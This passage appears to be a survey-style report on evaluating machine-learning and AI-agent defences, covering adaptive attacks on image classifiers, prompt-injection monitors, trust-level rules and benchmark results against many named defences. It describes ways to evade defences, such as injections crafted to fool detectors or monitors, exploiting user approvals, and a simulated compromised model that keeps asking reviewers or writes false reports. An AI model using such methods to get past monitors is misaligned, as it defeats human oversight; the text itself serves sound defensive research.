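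The main weakness of all these bounds is that they count parts, while attackers often exploit something that several parts share. If five sensors run the same software, one flaw can give an attacker control of all five, however hard it would be to break into three of them separately.

A designer can instead count suppliers. If three of the five sensors come from one manufacturer, an attacker who tampers with that manufacturer's software controls a majority. If no manufacturer supplies more than two, the system can survive an attack on any one manufacturer. But manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same open-source library, so the designer has to know what goes into each part.

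Shared training data causes the same problem in certified designs. The designer in the image example might build all 100 classifiers by adapting one public model to each group of examples. Someone who had tampered with that model could affect all 100 votes without adding an example to any group. The certificate would still be correct about the examples, but it would not cover this attack.

An attacker may not need to control any part of a defence to defeat it. When five models vote on the same photograph, a perturbation that transfers between them can make all five wrong. The attacker has compromised none of the models, so the system is still within any assumed limit on the number of compromised parts, even a limit of zero.

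## How designers reason about an attacker who adapts

A compromise bound limits only which parts an attacker controls, so a designer choosing between defences also has to work out how an attacker would respond to each one. Designers usually treat this problem as a game in which the defender moves first.

### The defender commits and the attacker replies

The defender chooses a defence *D*. The attacker studies it and picks whichever attack *A* gives the best result, written *V*(*D*, *A*). The defender should therefore choose *D* to

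minimise over D: max over A of V(D, A)

In this invented example, the figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | Yesterday's attack | New attack | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Q | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| R | 25% | 20% | 25% |

A designer who tests only against the earlier attack would choose P, which is the worst of the three once the attacker can adapt. R is then the best choice, although it does worst against the earlier attack.

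The defender can do slightly better by choosing at random for each input, using Q a quarter of the time and R the rest. Each attack then succeeds 22.5% of the time. This works even if the attacker knows these proportions, as long as they don't know which defence will handle the next input.

### What may stay secret

Kerckhoffs' principle lets a defence keep its keys and fresh random numbers secret, but not its design. It dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that an enemy who stole a military cipher system should gain nothing from it (Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*).

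Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model for machine learning should at least assume that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They accept that some other details might stay secret.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system may slow attackers' search for flaws, because they first have to work out how the system operates. But it is dangerous to make obscurity the main protection.

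Secrecy also affects who looks for flaws. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher who would report it. If examining an open system costs nothing, both have a reason to look. If examining a closed one costs 5, only the criminal does. Park and Park model this as a game with many hackers and prove that honest researchers are more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one. They assume that criminals usually gain more from a flaw, that many people are looking, and that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free. The proof does not directly apply if examining an open system costs everyone something, as a serious test of a machine-learning defence usually does.

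### What a secret key buys

Designers can calculate how much protection a secret key gives. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017) does this for defences that stop intruders from taking over a program by corrupting its memory. One such defence puts a secret random number, called a canary, next to the data an intruder would overwrite, and stops the program if the number changes. An intruder who makes *q* guesses at an *n*-bit canary has about a *q*/2ⁿ chance of success. For a 32-bit canary, a million guesses give about a 0.02% chance.

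Changing the key after each attempt makes little difference against blind guessing, but it matters much more if the attacker can learn the key in pieces. Ochoa and colleagues describe how attackers worked out another defence's fixed 32-bit key one byte at a time. This takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of about 4.3 billion. Changing the key for every input would make the attack far less likely to succeed.

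A second key can multiply the attacker's work if the attacker has to guess both keys in the same attempt. Two 16-bit keys have about 4.3 billion combinations. But if an error message shows which check failed, the attacker can guess the keys separately, in at most 131,072 attempts. Even without such a leak, a second defence sometimes adds nothing, because the guess that defeats the first also defeats the second.

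### Why averaging removes part of the protection

Random noise in a classifier rarely works as well as a key, because each noisy score contains some information about the true score, whereas an attacker usually learns almost nothing from a wrong guess at a key.

Suppose a small change to an image lowers the correct label's score from 0.80 to 0.79, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer. If the attacker queries each version of the image once, the noise in the difference is about 0.07, seven times the effect the attacker wants to detect. Averaging 200 queries for each version reduces the noise to 0.005, half the size of the effect. The attacker then needs 400 queries instead of the two that would be enough without noise, and doubling the defence's noise would raise the total to 1,600.

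Noise therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Adding more random choices may not make it much harder still, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an input that works for a moderate number of random draws will often work for new ones. An attacker can also get information from the randomness. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends the same probe several times and discards it if the answers differ. The randomised defence had misled a simpler attacker who trusted every answer.

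Randomness can weaken a defence against an attacker who keeps trying. An input that only occasionally gets past a random defence will probably get through if the attacker sends it often enough, whereas a deterministic defence that blocks it once will block it every time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They found that removing it makes a defence easier to test and does not weaken one that is truly robust.

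### Bias instead of noise

Averaging removes noise but not an error that is the same every time. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. The defence protects a classifier from attackers who can see its class probabilities but not its weights.

Such an attacker can estimate a gradient by making small random changes *u* to the image and seeing how the scores respond:

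g = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] uᵢ

Here *f* is the top class's lead over the runner-up, μ is the size of the change and *m* is the number of changes tried. The defence returns slightly altered probabilities, which give the attacker a different lead, *f̃*. It chooses them to

minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

where *y* is the true list of probabilities, *ỹ* is the altered one and ξ limits the difference between them. The top label always stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

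The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with at most 1,000 queries per image. Square, Sign and Bandit are established attacks that use only scores.

| Attack | No defence | Noise added to scores | Scores randomly rescaled | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 21.0% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Sign, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
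| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The defence mostly slows attackers down. In a sample of ten ImageNet pictures, the direction implied by the altered scores was between about 25° and 84° away from the true one on average, and often near 50°. A small step 50° away from the true direction still makes 64% (cos 50°) as much progress as a step along it. Some attacks instead try random changes and keep those that seem to help. Javeri and colleagues' theorem implies that an error of 50° makes such an attack misjudge at least 28% (50/180) of very small steps.

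They also tested gradient confusion with two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet model. Averaging ten answers to each query succeeded 24.0% of the time, and reversing direction when the attack stopped making progress succeeded 30.1% of the time. The highest success rates against two rival defences were 36.2% and 40.5%. But both adaptive attacks came from earlier work, and averaging cannot help against a defence that always returns the same answer to the same query. The ordinary Square attack succeeded against gradient confusion on this model 33.8% of the time, more often than either adaptive attack.

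An attacker who knows the design can switch to an attack that uses only the predicted label. This defence never changes the label, so such an attack would work exactly as well as on the undefended classifier. Or the attacker can build the image on a substitute model, which doesn't require the scores. The defence also gives legitimate users less accurate probabilities, which could matter if a confidence gate relies on them. On ImageNet, it moved the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other defences.

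### The dispute over assuming full knowledge

Gradient confusion gives no protection under a full white-box threat model, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore the altered scores. Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to judge such a defence under that threat model.

One reason to assume that an attacker has full knowledge is that secrets leak. Another is that attackers can often do without them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, for example, used public image encoders to attack commercial models. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) adds that people will try to break a defence once it is public. The paper replies to the designers of the Sabre defence, who had argued that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a claim of white-box robustness has to cover gradient-free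 attacks.

The opposing case is strongest for network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of hacking in traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real intruders cannot see such a detector's gradients and that its owners do not let outsiders query it. Intruders also have less freedom than someone altering a photograph, because many features of network traffic depend on one another. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. If they are right, defences against gradient attacks may not be worthwhile here, and a lightweight defence that would stop most intruders may fail a white-box test.

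Failing to find such an attacker is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since an input found with gradients may look like any other in a log. How likely one is also depends on the system, because someone attacking an image classifier can download similar models to practise on, while an intruder may have nothing comparable.

Designers could settle much of the dispute by saying what they are claiming. A claim that no attack within a budget can succeed needs a test in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. A claim that an attack takes at least 10,000 queries can assume that the weights are secret, but the designer should also explain why attackers could not make that many. Athalye and colleagues would not count extra effort as robustness. They do not consider one defence more robust than another merely because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

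### Making attacks unprofitable

Where a designer cannot make an attack impossible, it may be enough to make it unprofitable. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, model a system as a map of steps an intruder can take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the steps. Spending *d* on a step with attack surface *w* makes that step cost the attacker *d*/*w*, so steps with a larger surface are more expensive to defend. The defender tries to minimise the attacker's best return:

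return = total reward / total cost

The attacker knows how the defender has spent the budget. Suppose the budget is 18, the web server is worth 1 and has a surface of 9, and the database is worth 9 and has a surface of 1. An intruder has to take the server to reach the database. (These numbers reproduce the returns in an example of Barth and colleagues'.)

| Spent on server, database | Return from server only | Return from both |
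|---|---|---|
| 18, 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/2 = 5 |
| 9, 9 | 1/1 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| 0, 18 | 1/0, unlimited | 10/18 = 0.56 |

Layering is best here because both machines are worth attacking. If only the database had value, the best defence would be a perimeter. The defender would look for sets of steps that every route to the database must cross, and spend the whole budget on the set with the smallest total surface.

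Both calculations assume that the defender knows what attackers want. If only one of ten equally exposed targets is valuable, a defender who doesn't know which one it is has to spread the budget evenly. The attacker then gets ten times the return that an informed defender would allow.

A reactive defender instead learns from attacks, moving money towards the steps that attackers use. In a simple version, each attack doubles the weight of the step it used. If two steps start equal and three attacks all use the first, their weights become 8 to 1, and the first gets 89% of the budget. The defender takes every past attack into account, not just the latest one.

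Barth and colleagues prove that a more careful version does almost as well in the long run as the best fixed defence that a fully informed designer could have chosen. After *T* attacks on a system with |*E*| steps and a budget of *B*, the attacker's average profit is higher by at most about

B √( ln|E| / (2T) )

plus a smaller term. With ten steps, this is about 15% of the budget after 50 attacks and 5% after 500.

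The result applies only if the defender can observe past attacks, survive them, and move resources freely. These conditions roughly fit a spam filter that its owners keep updating, but not a safeguard against helping someone build a biological weapon, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

### Moving decisions outside the model

A designer can also take the decision away from the component that attackers know how to fool. This is common in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which people typed database commands into web forms. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding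 the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so the newer defences put a program called a monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor uses fixed rules to decide which of the model's proposed actions to allow.

Designers can prove things about such rules that they cannot prove about a model. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives every input a trust level according to where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web results. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels:

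level(result) = min(level₁, level₂, …)

An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level. A web page containing an instruction for the agent to delete a file cannot authorise the deletion, however persuasive the instruction is. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 input configurations up to a certain size, found no violations, and proved that the result extends to larger ones.

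The proof covers actions but not the text of the model's answers. For text, Shkolnikov relied on prompts that strip commands from untrusted material and label what remains. These raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the attacker adapted. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku instead of the summary the operator had asked for. None of the adaptive attacks triggered an unauthorised action.

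Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that a monitor prevents injected leaks through the content and order of an agent's messages if it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use to leak secrets when the agent first reads untrusted text. For example, suppose an agent looks up a private account number and then reads an email that tells it to open a web address containing that number. The request fails because the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection.

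If the agent reads the email and then a secret before it loses its email tool, an injected request can make it send the secret before the withdrawal. The rule also makes the agent less useful, because without the tool it can't reply to the message it has just read. Dongol's definition of security does not account for this loss of usefulness, and a monitor that refused everything would satisfy the definition.

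### Measured results for action rules

Rules protect only as well as they are written. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four monitors on 33 variants of attacks that would have worked without a monitor.

| Monitor | Variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on each request's details | 18 |
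| Hardened checks | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 |

The simple and hardened checks did equally well against attackers who did not vary the details of their requests, so a static test would not have shown the difference between them.

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest monitor with two small open-weight models, using attacks that did not adapt. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

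Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that builds security tools for agents, retested a published system called Progent with a small model. Progent checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes and updates. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% without Progent to 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack that tried to persuade the rule-writing model succeeded less often, at 2.6%, possibly because its gentler wording was also less persuasive to the agent. They tried only one adaptive attack, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks while under attack, 27% compared with 45%.

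### What the rules leave exposed

All these systems need correct labels. If an attacker tricks a user into pasting a malicious document, a system that trusts the user's input will trust the document too. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES, another system of this kind, anything without a label counts as trusted. Shkolnikov's proof also assumes that the operator has assigned every channel the right level.

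Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, such as an emailed request to add a meeting to a calendar. Designers usually ask the user to approve the action, but the approval gives attackers another target. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but an injected instruction makes the agent use her approval to send private data first. Asking her to approve the exact wording prevents this.

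People also make mistakes when they have to approve many requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who worked without a monitor, never got tired, and missed one harmful request in ten. A fully compromised model that kept asking got a severe action approved in 92.6% of attacks. A fixed limit on the number of requests restored some protection. The exact figure means little because the reviewer's behaviour was assumed, but a model that keeps asking would eventually get a harmful request past any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes.

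An attacker can also do harm with actions the rules permit. In the same simulations, a compromised model behind the strictest monitor succeeded in 23% of attacks, for example by putting false information in a report it was allowed to write. Aljumaily and colleagues counted none of these as severe, but their scale rates only the tool used, so writing any file scores 3 out of 10, even a false safety report. Rules about actions also don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

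Information can leak even when the user has approved every message sent. In Dongol's example, if the private data exactly matches the approved reply, the injected message goes out one step early and the monitor blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same text either way, but someone who can measure when it arrives learns whether the data matches the reply.

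## Testing a defence against attacks on its parts

A test of a defence is more useful if evaluators attack the parts separately and together, remove or replace them one at a time, and check the attack as carefully as the defence. They can't tell from a single attack success rate for the whole defence which part stopped the attacks, or whether the attack was any good.

### A worked example

Suppose a system for sorting photographs has three parts. A filter smooths each image, three classifiers vote on the label, and an uncertainty gate accepts the winning label only if the classifiers are confident enough. Otherwise a person looks at the photograph. The attacker wants the system to accept a wrong label and has a budget of 8/255. The tester uses 100 unaltered photographs that the system labels correctly and accepts.

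The tester starts with an undefended control, which here is one classifier with no filter, gate or vote. An attack that beats the control on 99 photographs at least works on an easy target, but if it beats the control on only ten, a low success rate against the full defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Narisetty and colleagues had this problem when they retested Progent, the system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. In one of their three groups of tasks, the attack success rate was 0% both with and without Progent. They read the agent's logs and found that the injected instructions had reached the model, which did not follow them. That group could not show whether Progent works, so the evidence came from the other two, where attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% and 58% of the time.

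Next, the tester attacks each part alone. They attack the filter by looking for changes that survive smoothing and still fool a classifier. They attack the gate by changing the confidence while keeping the label, then measure how far the AUROC falls. They attack the vote by trying to get two of the three classifiers to choose the same wrong label. The tester can then combine the attacks that work, but their separate success rates don't predict the result for the whole system, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with safeguards around a language model.

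The tester then attacks the whole system and several altered versions of it. The invented figures below are the numbers of photographs, out of 100, on which each attack succeeded.

| Version | Static attack | Attack aimed at this version | Attack built with an average in place of the vote, then transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole defence | 4 | 22 | 58 |
| Without the filter | 9 | 24 | 60 |
| Without the gate | 31 | 35 | 88 |
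| Average in place of the vote | 6 | 70 | – |

The static attack uses the images that fooled the undefended classifier. For the last column, the tester replaces the vote with the average of the classifiers' probabilities, which gives PGD a smoother gradient. The tester then tries the resulting images on the version that votes.

The most important comparison is between 22 and 58 in the first row. The direct attack missed at least 36 photographs that it could have beaten, because the vote was hiding the gradient, as CrossMax did. Any successful transfer proves that a defence is vulnerable, but the tester would have learned much less if only five transferred images had succeeded. The rest might have failed because the vote stopped them or because they were fitted too closely to the averaging version, so a failed transfer does not prove that a defence is robust.

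The filter seems to contribute almost nothing, since 58 and 60 are too close to tell apart with 100 photographs. The gate stops 13 photographs under the direct attack (35 − 22) and 30 under the stronger one (88 − 58). Because a part's apparent value depends on the attack, the tester should repeat the removals whenever someone finds a better attack. Sometimes a defence works better without one of its parts because attackers can exploit that part, as when false laser points made the CARLO filter delete real cars.

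Counted photograph by photograph, the direct and transferred attacks might together beat 61, which is then the figure to report.

### Varying the budget, the attack and the number of attempts

The tester should raise the budget and check that the attack's success rate rises towards 100%. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the system should accept as a dog. If the attack still fails on 40% of photographs at that budget, the attack is faulty. Turning every picture grey isn't enough to beat this system, because the gate would probably send it to a person.

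The tester should also try attacks that use only the system's scores or only its final labels. If one of them does better than PGD, that is a sign of gradient masking.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent facing adaptive prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The real figures rise more slowly, probably because some cases are much harder than others, but a test limited to one attempt would still have greatly understated the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

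Finally, the tester measures how the defence affects legitimate users. *APEX* (2026) compares its defence for AI agents with a rival called StackOne. Under adaptive attack, StackOne rejected more of the agent's actions, so fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. Judged by the attack success rate alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

### Planting an adversarial input

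When an attack finds no adversarial input, the tester needs to know whether one existed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) adapted the unit test from software engineering, which runs a piece of code on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial input certainly exists, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one.

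The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, the tester generates two groups of randomly altered copies, an inner group well inside the budget and a boundary group exactly at its limit. The tester then trains a new last layer to label the original image and the inner group "0" and the boundary group "1", and skips the image if the layer can't separate the two classes perfectly. For the remaining images, every boundary copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original.

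The attack then has to find any permitted image labelled "1". Its test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes usually succeed too, the test is too easy to be informative.

A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the regular test, the boundary group contains only images that the detector accepts. But the detector may accept nearly everything in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack must find one of those. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both tests.

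Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two with stronger attacks. Failing the test means that the evaluation could not have shown the defence to be robust, though the defence may still be robust. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the real defence may be harder to search than the altered one.

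*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) applied the unit test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence that uses the CrossMax combining rule. The evaluation passed on only 60% of images. On the other 40%, the attack missed an adversarial input that was known to exist, so the attack's failures against the real defence were poor evidence of robustness.

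A planted image would have to get through all three parts of the photograph-sorting system. The tester could retrain the last layers of two classifiers so that both give the planted images the same wrong label, and keep only the planted images that the gate accepts after filtering.

### Watching the loss

The tester should also plot the attack's loss against the number of steps. When the attack works properly, the loss improves quickly and then levels off, and running ten times as many steps changes it little. If the loss is still improving when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. If the loss hardly improves or fluctuates, the gradient is not guiding the search.

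Zhang and colleagues saw the second pattern when they attacked CrossMax directly. The loss had trouble converging, though it converged well on the version that used a mean. They also mapped the loss at points near an image, moving in two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example, and found many sharp spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices made the map much smoother. Averaging over those choices revealed the overall slope, though small spikes remained. From this they could tell that the randomness was hindering the attack and that averaging over it was a remedy to try.

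Some failures come from the attack's code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many robustness tests use unverified implementations and give different attacks unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions, so testers can start from a good one.

### The bug in the first report against CrossMax

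An attack can also be too strong because it breaks the rules. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of the report that Zhang and colleagues later had to correct, reported a robust accuracy for the defence of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, under a budget of 8/255.

Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, and got different results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) attributes the difference to an error in how the attack's code limited perturbations. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and the code kept the image in each round within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each round after the first started from the altered image that the previous round had produced, so the code measured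 the change from that image when it should have measured it from the original photograph.

A pixel that began at 60 could therefore reach 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 in the twentieth. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255, enough to cover a picture in visible noise. Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

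A short separate script would have caught the error. The script should load the finished images and the original test set from disk and reject every image in which any pixel changed by more than the budget. It should share no code with the attack, since a mistake in shared code would affect both. It should also run the complete defence again on the saved images, with fresh random choices, and count the successes itself.

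The bug invalidated the headline figures but not the main finding. It affected only the last stages of the attack, so the results up to and including EOT are unchanged in the corrected report, which ends with robust accuracies of 11.3% and 13.8%. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence, a figure he called preliminary. This is still less than half of the 48% the designers originally reported.

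Fort also questions whether every attack that still succeeds should count. Some images that fooled the defence within the budget seemed to fool people too. At a lecture, he showed altered pictures of a house and the sea, and the audience, choosing from a short list, mostly picked "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable. The budget is meant to allow only changes that should not matter, and a tester can check whether it does by looking at a sample of the successful images.

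### Twelve language-model defences

The largest adaptive re-evaluation of language-model defences is by Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and kept the best attempts. The first used gradients to search for prompts. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth used human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

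For each defence, they picked the methods they expected to work best. The table gives the highest success rate they reported for an automated attack.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
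| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret | every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

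The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. On the benchmark's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags any action that occurs in both runs, since such an action probably came from injected text. Without this information, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time. With it, the search soon found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. In the attacks on detectors, the attacker could see each detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but they still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated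 attackers.

On a subset of the tasks, people succeeded in every scenario and the automated search succeeded in 69%. The effort wasn't equal, because hundreds of people shared the work and one success was enough. The competition did include a proper control, an undefended version of every defended challenge.

The success rates for different defences aren't comparable, since the benchmarks and attacks varied. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which exploited the scoring rule rather than a weakness in the defence. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, because a language model that judges success can be fooled like any other component.

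### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with white-box access to both the agent and the defence. They used 100 cases from a benchmark in which text from a tool, such as an email or a review, contains a malicious instruction. The two agents were Vicuna-7B, guided by a prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained to use tools. They tested only six of the defences on the Llama 3 agent because the other two did not suit its fixed conversation format.

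The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time in every combination of defence and agent. Against the two defences that use a model to judge whether text is malicious, Zhan and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the agent and one for fooling the detector, as in attacks on an image classifier and its detector. If the agent and the detector split text into tokens differently, the attack alternates between the two losses at each step. A detector trained to recognise injections caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama.

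Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Llama with a defence therefore did worse against adaptive attacks than undefended Llama did against the original ones. The adaptive attacks add text optimised with the model's own gradients, which would presumably also work on the undefended agent, so this comparison does not show that the defences made Llama more vulnerable. The fair control is the same optimised attack with the defence switched off. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected normal use.

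### Benchmarks from 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests agents that use websites. The attacker adds a pop-up with innocent wording, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads somewhere harmful, and the screenshot does not show where. An attack counts as successful if the agent completes the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and for four of the defences. It covers two agents, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields.

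| Defence | List and screenshots, fixed | List and screenshots, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard (examines the screenshot) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (shows the agent examples of caution) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
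| WARD-2B (classifies the page) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. Compared with having no defence, most of the defences hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so adapting to them could add only a few percentage points. SnapGuard is the clearest example of a defence that looks stronger in a static test than it is against an adaptive attacker. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, so the attacker had only to change the page's appearance. Several of the defences had stopped almost every attack in an older benchmark, where the malicious purpose of the pop-ups was obvious from their text.

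The benchmark's designers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the success rate of attacks on both agents fell to 0%. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The 0% was measured on fixed pages of the kind the detector had trained on, so it is not evidence about an attacker who adapts to the new detector.

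In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack an agent for 15 rounds. The attacker reads each response before trying again, while the agent remembers nothing between rounds. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Repetition could explain much of this rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, which is a strong reason to test with more than one attacker.

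Averages hid large differences between the defending models. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

### A protocol for action-level defences

Monitors that control an agent's actions need a different kind of test, because an attacker who fools the model must still get past the monitor. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the monitor's rules and tries four approaches: optimising text against the particular monitor, making untrusted data look trusted, tricking the user into approving an action, and leaking information through side channels such as timing. The protocol uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.

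The tester measures how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended agent. The tester also records how often the system asks the user for approval and how much computation the monitor adds. The number of approval requests matters because a monitor can look secure by passing every difficult decision to a tired user.

Narisetty and colleagues' own trial of Progent covers only a small part of this protocol. They used eight user tasks from each group and did not try optimised text or attacks that use only permitted actions. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent. They say that strong results under the full protocol would show monitors to be a real advance on detectors, but that nobody yet knows whether monitors would achieve such results.

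### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* repeated the advice to design each attack by hand.

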